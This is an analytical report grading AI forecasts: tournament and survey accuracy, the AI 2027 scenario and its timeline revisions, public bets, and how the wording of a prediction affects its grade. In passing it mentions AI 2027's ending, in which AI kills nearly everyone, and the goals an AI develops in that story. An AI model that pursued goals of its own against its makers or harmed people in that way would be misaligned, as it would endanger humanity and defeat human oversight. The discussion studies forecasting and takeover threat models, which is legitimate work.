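Superforecasters made larger errors than experts on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall, even when the experts were answering questions in their own field. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

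Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat the no-change forecast or the trend forecast. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Such questions favour simple rules. On AI, however, the no-change forecast could be far off. For MATH, it would have been Minerva's 50%, while the best score at the end of 2024 was about 95%, according to Metaculus.

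The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. Weak evidence suggests it beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend forecast. Taking the median cancels errors in opposite directions, as when some people forecast too low a price for hydrogen and others too high a price, but it cannot remove an error that nearly everyone shares, such as giving olympiad gold a very low probability.

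The average political expert in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) had not beaten simple rules either. But Tetlock had chosen people for their profession, while the institute had chosen its superforecasters for their record of accuracy. The superforecasters still failed to beat simple rules individually, which suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the questions.

Whether expertise helps also depends on the subject. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) examines geopolitical forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes in national borders. On the topics where expertise gave no advantage, accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead.

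### Why superforecasters expected less from AI

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, described the discussions in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments with AI. Sceptics also remembered that technologies such as the internet had affected economic growth less than enthusiasts predicted. McCluskey could not get them to look closely enough at the recent results to see why he disagreed.

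He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. He also thought the organisers spread the discussion too thinly by asking everyone to concentrate on at least 15 questions. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

The superforecasters were sceptical about AI because they had observed that people often exaggerate the effects of new technologies, not simply because they preferred the status quo. The same scepticism would have improved the climate forecasts, where superforecasters were too optimistic, though less so than experts. But forecasters who reason this way assume that language models fit the usual pattern without checking whether the models' results still do.

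The two groups' central forecasts may not have been far apart. The organisers, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, wrote that the groups differed little or not at all on benchmark performance in 2030. Experts may therefore have given the high scores of 2024 more probability because they were less certain, rather than because they expected much faster progress.

### Near-term accuracy and long-term risk

The institute had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would help show whose views on long-term risks to trust. The median superforecaster put the probability that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a fall in world population to below 5,000) by 2100 at 0.38%, while domain experts put it at about 3%. When the institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy, it found no consistent relation between accuracy and beliefs about risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none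 was statistically significant.

A forecaster who is wrong about the speed of AI progress may still be right about extinction, because the disagreement about extinction depends on much more than speed. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave their probability of extinction again, supposing that AGI would exist by 2070, and the median rose only to 1%. Most of the gap between the groups would therefore remain even if superforecasters accepted that AGI was coming.

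Superforecasters' long-range forecasts were also hard to reconcile with each other. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* puts their forecasts of quantities such as computing costs into a model by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. The model estimates when developers could afford enough computing power to create transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. With these inputs, it gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the institute asked superforecasters directly, their median was 3.75%. They may have had good reasons to reject the model, since it assumes that developers with enough computing power would succeed. But the gap is large enough that a forecaster who gave both sets of numbers should be able to explain it.

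More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. That question is easy to resolve, but the answer depends on one person's judgement.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Unlike most participants in the 2022 tournament, most respondents to a later survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, expected AI to advance quickly. The survey, described in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and asked about outcomes at the end of 2025.

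Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. AI Digest had recruited respondents mainly through social media and its newsletter, so the sample was self-selected. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of these had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2042. Three-quarters of AI Digest's respondents gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

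The survey included five benchmarks. RE-Bench is a set of open-ended machine learning engineering problems on which an expert's reference solution scores 1. SWE-bench Verified is the software test that OpenAI later audited. Cybench contains 40 tasks from professional hacking contests, OSWorld tests ordinary computer use, and FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems.

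| Quantity | Starting value given | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

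The no-change forecast would have been much too low on all five benchmarks. The median respondent came very close on two, expected too little progress on Cybench and OSWorld, and expected too much on SWE-bench Verified. These forecasts did much better than the 2022 tournament's, but they looked only one year ahead and came from people who followed AI closely.

Some of the accuracy was luck, because the overall median of 40% combined two groups with opposite errors. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3, and the reported record on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. Respondents who forecast after the announcement seem to have treated one large jump as a sign that more would follow.

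The o3 announcement also helps explain why forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Some respondents started from o3's reported score of almost 72%, but this was the best of five attempts, and the survey's rules allowed only one. They also expected scores to rise quickly towards 90%, as they often do once models start to make progress on a benchmark.

Epoch AI was puzzled that this did not happen. It doubted that faulty problems were to blame because it estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems had errors. In a later audit, OpenAI found faulty checks affecting about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, which makes faulty problems a more plausible explanation. A model that solved every problem correctly, but had not learned the expected answers in training, might therefore have scored only about 84%.

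### The misses on Cybench and revenue

Forecasts were further off for Cybench than for any other benchmark. Only a few dozen people explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI found two common mistakes in what they wrote. Some said the tasks were hard without looking at how quickly scores had been rising on other benchmarks. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, which might attract scrutiny by suggesting that their models could carry out cyberattacks.

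The survey also contributed to the error by giving the record as 35%. Its organisers did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The median respondent predicted a rise of 27 points, to 62%. The same rise from 45% would have given 72%, halving the gap to the actual result of 82%.

The $4.7 billion revenue figure was also out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of the year, the three companies' combined annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion. Annualised revenue is the current monthly figure multiplied by 12, so for a fast-growing company it can be much higher than revenue for the whole year. Some respondents may have confused the two, but of the 33 who gave reasons, nine clearly had annualised revenue in mind and only two clearly did not.

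The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. That growth from the correct starting value would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated starting figure explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth. Many respondents wrote that they were extending past growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew by a factor of almost five. People who expected unusually fast progress in AI still underestimated how quickly revenue would grow.

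Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The result fell within about 86% of these ranges for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. Many people's revenue forecasts were too confident as well as too low.

Public concern was the clearest case of expecting too much change. The median respondent thought the share of Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem would rise about fivefold, but it rose by about half. Respondents who predicted a share above 5% expected job losses and worries about AI safety to attract much more attention. Epoch AI suspects that others picked a small round number, such as 1% or 2%.

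The results for OpenAI's own risk ratings were mixed. Respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium and a 65% chance that it would do the same for model autonomy, and both happened. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. The organisers said in May 2025 that they would be unable to resolve this question because OpenAI had changed its safety framework, but the final results count it as a "yes".

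### Short and long timelines

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher forecasts for benchmarks such as FrontierMath than those who expected them later, but the two groups were almost equally accurate. Across the five benchmarks, the average accuracy score was −0.014 for the first group and 0.059 for the second, on a scale where individuals ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, a difference at least this large would appear about 39% of the time.

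One reason may be that higher forecasts scored better on Cybench and OSWorld but worse on SWE-bench Verified. Three staff members of AI Futures Project, which expects fast progress, finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did particularly well on Cybench but overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench. These ranks may overstate how well the staff as a whole did, because participants could choose whether to reveal their names.

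Another reason is that a person's timeline need not depend on benchmark scores. Epoch AI compares Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, with Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. An important difference between them is how much they think benchmark results reveal about progress towards human-level AI, so accurate benchmark forecasts would not show which of them is right.

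### The 2026 survey and early results

AI Futures Project and AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026 and accepted forecasts until 25 January. The questions again cover benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, and they add "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up people's work. The results are provisional because the forecasts are for all of 2026.

The question about METR's time horizon doubling time may be hard to resolve. A Manifold prediction market, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, copies the question, which is to predict the best estimate of the doubling time as of 31 December. If METR releases a new set of tasks, the new results count only if the set is a clear successor of comparable difficulty. METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, so the organisers may have to decide whether it qualifies.

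Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, has published an early check of forecasts that she made separately in January 2026. In each of five areas, she chose one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. By 13 August, she judged them as follows:

| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Status | Task with a 20% chance | Status |
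|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player after 50 hours of *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
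| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her probabilities don't clearly support this. In January she gave five tasks an 80% chance and five a 20% chance, which implies about five successes by the end of December, or about three by mid-August if they arrive evenly through the year. By mid-August AI had clearly managed two tasks and probably a third. The mathematics paper was in dispute because AI had found new proofs but might not explain them well enough to publish. Cotra also relied heavily on two AI models to judge the tasks, and the models sometimes disagreed.

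Cotra's forecast for METR's time horizon looked too low much sooner. As she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the best measured horizon in January was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She chose a median of 24 hours to allow for faster recent growth, with a 20% chance of a figure below about 15 hours. In February, METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, and by early March she considered her forecast clearly too low. Up to June, however, no measurement under METR's standard rules had clearly passed 24 hours.

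Superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than experts do on at least one measure. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey of its regular panel. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037.

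## Public predictions, scenarios and bets by named people

People who make predictions in public choose their own subjects, dates and wording, whereas participants in a tournament all answer the same questions, set by the organisers. Other people later choose which public predictions to repeat. These choices can create the appearance of a bias. A list of missed deadlines for human-level AI contains only predictions of too much change, while a list of things people wrongly said AI would never do contains only predictions of too little. Even perfectly calibrated forecasters would make enough errors to fill both lists.

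Jessica Taylor publishes a yearly review that collects notable AI predictions and grades those that have come due. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she judged 12 predictions about 2025 and found one correct, one partly correct and ten false or mostly false. Nine of the ten overestimated AI progress. For example, one person predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, but the best score was 37.2%. The tenth was Taylor's own prediction from 2023 that AI would still fail at a certain kind of word puzzle.

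In the prize contests, by contrast, forecasters mostly underestimated benchmark scores. The two results are compatible because Taylor's sample isn't representative, as she points out. People who expect an ordinary year seldom announce it, so public predictions probably come mostly from people who expect striking progress.

Marking a prediction "false" also doesn't show how wrong it was. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. None did. In late November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. If the proof holds up, McLau had the wrong year and company, but he was much closer than anyone who thought AI was decades away from such a result.

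### A complete record

A fair record includes every prediction a person made, even the dull ones. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, comes close to this. It ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, grades them in the following edition and never edits the original wording. It has graded 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

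The authors grade themselves, and they advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. The overall hit rate is 48% if all partial hits count as misses and 67% if they all count as hits. The predictions made in 2025 produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so their hit rate ranges from 20% to 70%, depending on how the partial hits are counted.

The success rate is also a poor measure of skill, because the predictions have no probabilities attached. Getting 48% right would be impressive if each event had a 20% chance, but poor if each had an 80% chance. The authors argue that most of their predictions concern unlikely events, and that they could have scored well by always predicting that nothing unusual would happen. This is plausible, but readers can't check how unlikely the events were.

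Most of the misses were errors of timing. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model. This was also wrong after a year but came true later.

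A prediction that something will happen within a year can fail only if the event comes late or not at all, so such misses don't show that the authors habitually expect too much too soon. When they predicted a decline, in investment in humanoid robots, they expected too little. They describe that as their worst recent miss.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

A scenario is a more ambitious kind of prediction, a dated story about how events will unfold. The best-known early example for AI is "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten, April 2025) that it read like a slightly garbled history of the years since.

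Alexander names three errors in Kokotajlo's forecasts. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which had not happened. Although Kokotajlo is known for predicting fast progress, he expected two of the three developments too late.

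Alexander was a friendly reviewer who was working with Kokotajlo on a new scenario at the time. He did not count the post's claims or grade them one by one, and the forecast period had not yet ended.

Selection is also a problem. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and this post became famous because it turned out well. If a thousand people each had a 1% chance of writing something so accurate by luck, about ten would have done so. Judging the same person by their next forecast avoids this problem, because readers were already paying attention to it before anyone knew how it would turn out.

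### AI 2027

That second forecast is AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI agents improve steadily until the end of 2026. In early 2027 they take over programming at the leading AI company. This speeds up AI research, and about a year later the company has AI far better than the best people at every mental task. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI kills nearly everyone.

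Readers often took the year in the title of *AI 2027* as the authors' best guess. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. His median had moved later by the time they published, but changing the dates would have meant rewriting much of the story. All the authors still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. Their rough median for an AI that could do all of a top company's programming was 2028.

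Lifland also said that many individual details were unlikely. The authors gave a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI develops in the story. Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have produced a likely story either. If a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely version of any single month does not include it, but it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. A missed detail is therefore weak evidence against a scenario, and it is fairer to grade the scenario on the speed and general direction of events.

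### Measuring the pace

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, it estimated a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means progress matched the prediction, 2 means it was twice as fast, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. For example, if a quantity was predicted to reach some level in 10 months but took 20, the pace would be 0.5.

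| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon for programming | two curves | pace of 0.66 or 1.04 |
| Speed-up of AI software research | not comparable | pace of 0.17 |

They then averaged the paces within each category and combined the categories. This gave 58% to 66%, depending on the method, which they report as roughly 65%. The 15 individual predictions have a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If those seven averaged 95%, for example, the other eight would have averaged about 58%.

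The authors prefer the lower figure, 65%, because they were less sure what AI would be able to do with a given amount of computing power than how much computing power companies would have. That is a sensible reason, and the choice makes their forecast look worse. Still, an equally simple average gives a figure ten points higher.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI's progress from automating programming to superintelligence, which takes a year in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. It would begin close to the authors' original median of 2028, so the scenario was too fast by about as much as they had privately expected.

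The clearest error was on SWE-bench Verified, a software test that OpenAI later showed to be flawed. The prediction was 10.5 points too high. The best score at the time of the prediction was 72%, so a forecast of no change would have been only 2.5 points too low. The revenue prediction was slightly too low.

### Two curves for one forecast

The time-horizon result depends on which of two forecasts a grader uses. The authors published a graph with an erroneous curve for METR's 80% time horizon. Progress was at 66% of the pace predicted by that curve, but at 104% of the pace predicted by a typical curve from their actual model. A critic can hold the authors to the graph because readers saw it, while a defender can point to the model. Forecasters can avoid this dispute by publishing a table of predicted values and naming it as the official forecast.

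Uplift, the speed-up of AI research, caused more confusion. The blog Second Thoughts argued that it was the most important part of the forecast, because the later story depends on AI accelerating its own development. It added that, by the forecasters' own estimate, uplift was only 17% of what they had predicted. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the figure referred to pace and was low mainly because they had overestimated uplift at the start. METR later ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer to complete tasks when allowed to use AI tools from early 2025.

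An invented example shows how a wrong starting point can have this effect. Suppose forecasters thought AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.30 and predicted 1.50 a year later. The factor actually rose from 1.13 to 1.33, an increase of 0.20, as predicted. But measured from the assumed starting point of 1.30, it seems to have risen by only 0.03, or 15% of the predicted increase.

The authors were therefore roughly right about the growth, if their estimates of uplift can be trusted. But Second Thoughts fairly pointed out that the level also matters, because AI that speeds up research by a third is further from taking it over than AI that speeds it up by half.

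### Grading the story

The descriptions in *AI 2027* are harder to grade than the numbers. The scenario predicted that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants but struggle to get many people to use them, which fits what happened in 2025. It also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its authors now estimate a lead of at most two months. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can grade claims about whether a model shares its makers' goals until something goes badly wrong.

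*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, was more favorable. It found that essentially every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, about one month late. The scenario was only about five months old in August, so it took six months to cover five months of story. That is a pace of 83%, which is closer to 65% than a one-month delay suggests. At that pace, events the scenario places in early 2027 would happen about four months late.

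A reader of Second Thoughts raised the more basic objection that AI 2027 contains two stories. In the first, AI improves much as it has before, and in the second, from early 2027, it suddenly takes over most office work. Getting the first right does not imply that the second is right. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who expects slower economic change, predicted in 2025 that AI 2027 would look roughly correct until around 2029. He also predicted that the share of Americans in the labour force would not fall by more than half by then. If he is right, AI 2027 could match events for several more years without this showing that its ending was right.

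### The revisions of 2026

The authors have changed their dates several times since publishing the scenario. In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian news report based on a Guardian article, reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected autonomous AI programming in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. These dates match the ones Taylor quotes from Lifland, May 2031 and July 2034. Kokotajlo's median for automated programming was late 2029, so the news reports seem to have attributed one author's dates to the whole group.

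By April the dates were moving earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's date changed partly because new data from METR led him to shorten his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

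He also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This was a judgement about what the measure means, not something he had to conclude from the data. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, that change alone moves the predicted date about six months earlier.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their estimate of the pace from 65% to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The rise does not necessarily mean that progress had sped up, because they had dropped some older predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified. They also listed several misses, including that China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort and that the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario assumed. Their largest error was expecting much more public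 concern about AI than their chosen survey recorded.

The same update contains a simple forecast that readers can check by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20. He assumed that the speed-up minus one, which was then 1, would double every five months. It has to reach 19, which takes

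log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

or until about May 2028. The result depends heavily on the first number. Kokotajlo cites a METR study with results between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR believed were too low, and a survey of Anthropic's staff with an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would move the date back by about a year.

The August forecasts also became conditional on companies developing AI as fast as is technically feasible. This condition makes the predictions clearer but harder to prove wrong, because the authors can say it was not met if companies or governments deliberately slow down.

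### Ahead of schedule and behind it

The largest revision came in November, after METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration to calculate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That put progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

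Such a large change within three months warrants some caution because it rests mainly on one report, and Anthropic withheld that report's key evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, called for far more and better evidence. If the speed-up is 1.3, the low end of METR's range, reality might not be ahead of the scenario.

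In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting and others are making changes they should have made months earlier. He gives the example of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

In the same month, Naam argued from OpenAI's internal data that AI was falling further and further behind the AI 2027 scenario. His figures cover real research tasks, while METR's estimate covers well-defined tests, so both claims can be true. But "the pace of AI 2027" isn't an accurate summary of both.

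Some of the predictions for the end of 2026 are less open to interpretation. One was that the leading company's annualised revenue would reach $55 billion. Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July, about five months early. Another was that the leading company would be worth $2.5 trillion. In late September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

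In February, the time horizon was on schedule by the more favourable curve, but staying on schedule will be difficult. That curve reaches 120 hours, or about three working weeks, at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The best measured value in May was between three and four hours. To reach 120 hours by December, the time horizon would have to double about every six weeks, but in recent data it has doubled about every four months. METR's tasks may also be too short to measure a time horizon that long.

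### Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus, a retired professor at New York University and a prominent critic of language models, called AI 2027 a work of fiction. He has also made predictions with deadlines. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, turning published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

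The requirement that AI manage eight of the ten tasks is stricter than it may seem. If AI had an 80% chance at each task, independent of the others, the chance of at least eight successes would be 68%. With a 70% chance at each, it would be 38%. The tasks are not really independent, but a few, such as the Nobel-level discovery, are much harder than the rest, and Brundage loses the bet if AI fails at more than two.

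In 2025 Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks on the same list by the end of that year, and said he would not be shocked if none were reliably solved. Taylor graded this correct and thought that AI could perhaps do one of them, the reading comprehension task. The result does little to show which side is right, because a person who expected eight tasks to be solved by the end of 2027 could easily have expected fewer than five to be solved two years earlier.

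Brundage's most notable prediction for 2025 was that AI would become capable of causing a very serious incident, with hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Taylor graded it "likely false" because she saw no strong sign that it was true. Her verdict is less certain than the one on Marcus because Brundage was predicting a dangerous capability, which can exist without anyone having used it.

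The bet remains open for another year. AI now looks most likely to succeed at the mathematical task. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic used Claude to shorten its computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. However, checking a proof that AI helped to write is not quite the same as translating any proof from the published literature, and it is not evidence of how well AI can handle films or novels.

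Unlike most public predictions, a bet requires two people who disagree to accept the same wording. The odds can also indicate what they believe. In 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that within five years AI would be able to produce number theory papers good enough for *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 each. At odds of 3 to 1, Besiroglu would win three times what he could lose, so he profits on average if the probability of success is above 25%. Taking the bet therefore does not show that he thought success more likely than not.

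### Can AI forecast better than people?

Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, put a probability on each of several dozen predictions and challenged anyone who disagreed to do the same. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and expect very fast progress. They acknowledge that their questions are strongly correlated. Three of them have early deadlines:

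| Prediction | Deadline | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores over 90% on SWE-bench Verified | August 2026 | 85% | Met, on a developer's own figures |
| AI forecasts geopolitical events better than most trained people | November 2026 | 60% | Depends on the comparison |
| AI can do 8-hour programming tasks half the time | March 2027 | 90% | Met in February 2026 |

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. That meets the wording of the first prediction, which did not require an independent test. It is less clear whether the result shows the progress Ren and Khoja had in mind because, given the test's faulty checks, a score well above 84% may partly reflect material in the model's training data.

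The third prediction was right, but it was a safe one. The best time horizon was already about five hours when Ren and Khoja published their list in December 2025, and extrapolating even METR's slower trend would have put it at eight hours by about May 2026.

Ren and Khoja meant the second prediction as a challenge to *AI Snake Oil*, a newsletter by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who they say had predicted that it would not come true for at least a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, as earlier technologies did. They think that geopolitical events are hard to predict mainly because the events themselves are so uncertain, and that extra intelligence would therefore improve forecasts little.

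The two sides compare AI with slightly different human opponents. Ren and Khoja specify people who work without AI assistance, while Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind trained people, particularly teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools. If an AI system beat most individuals but lost to such a team, each side could claim to have been right.

Ren and Khoja's rules also allow a "yes" if AI gets a lower Brier score than a respected forecasting platform on a representative set of questions. If the system can see the platform's forecasts, it could win by copying them and making a few small improvements. That would be useful, but it would not show that AI can do without the human forecasters. Beating ForecastBench's human score, which dates from 2024, would not show that either. Still, the median superforecaster expected AI to pass that score only in 2028, so Ren and Khoja's 60% forecast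 for November 2026 was bold.

A good test would give AI systems, unaided individuals and teams with tools the same new questions at the same time, and hide other people's forecasts from all of them. It would also define in advance how large a difference counts as "meaningful". If AI beat the individuals but not the teams, that would meet Ren and Khoja's own standard without refuting Narayanan and Kapoor.

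### When the wording decides the grade

Even a prediction with a number and a date can be hard to grade. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series "Situational Awareness" that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The review *How did Leopold do?* called this his clearest miss, because the best figure so far was $60 billion. A reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two was not bad, especially since it was not yet April, and the reviewer softened the wording. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* handled such disputes better by listing the evidence that would change each grade.

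The best-known dispute about wording concerns Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said in March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months. He did not specify whose code or how to measure the share. Taylor graded the prediction false in the relevant sense and added that the number of lines of code was not a relevant measure.

Amodei was clearly wrong if he meant all the code in the world, but closer if he meant lines of code at Anthropic. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80% of the code it merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A prediction of 10% would have been much further off than Amodei's. But May 2026 was eight months after his deadline, and "over 80%" doesn't show that the share had reached 90%.

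AI's share of the lines also differs from its share of the work. Suppose AI writes 900 lines of a 1,000-line program, and engineers spend one day deciding what the program should do and another finding the mistakes. AI has written 90% of the code, but the engineers still have two days of work. A reader who concluded from Amodei's prediction that programmers would soon have little to do was going beyond what he literally said.

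In a larger prediction that will soon be due, Anthropic expected "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities at least equal to a Nobel Prize winner's in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but argues that Anthropic should have been more precise and added predictions for the period before the deadline. Its author therefore proposed stricter definitions and explained why he thought the prediction would fail. Because he proposed them before the deadline, neither side can now choose a definition to suit the result.

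Amodei could just as easily have made his prediction testable by saying, "In September 2025, AI will have written at least 90% of the lines in all code merged at Anthropic, by a count that an outside auditor has checked." He could have made a second prediction about how many hours engineers would spend on each project. Someone who expected AI to write most of the code without replacing many programmers could then have agreed with the first prediction and bet against the second.

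## Using track records to choose between competing forecasts

When two forecasters disagree, the one who gave the actual outcome a higher probability may only have been lucky, so their next forecast is not necessarily the more reliable one. How much past outcomes should change our trust in each forecaster depends on how far apart their probabilities were, how many separate outcomes there are, and whether the next question resembles the earlier ones.

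### The ratio of two probabilities

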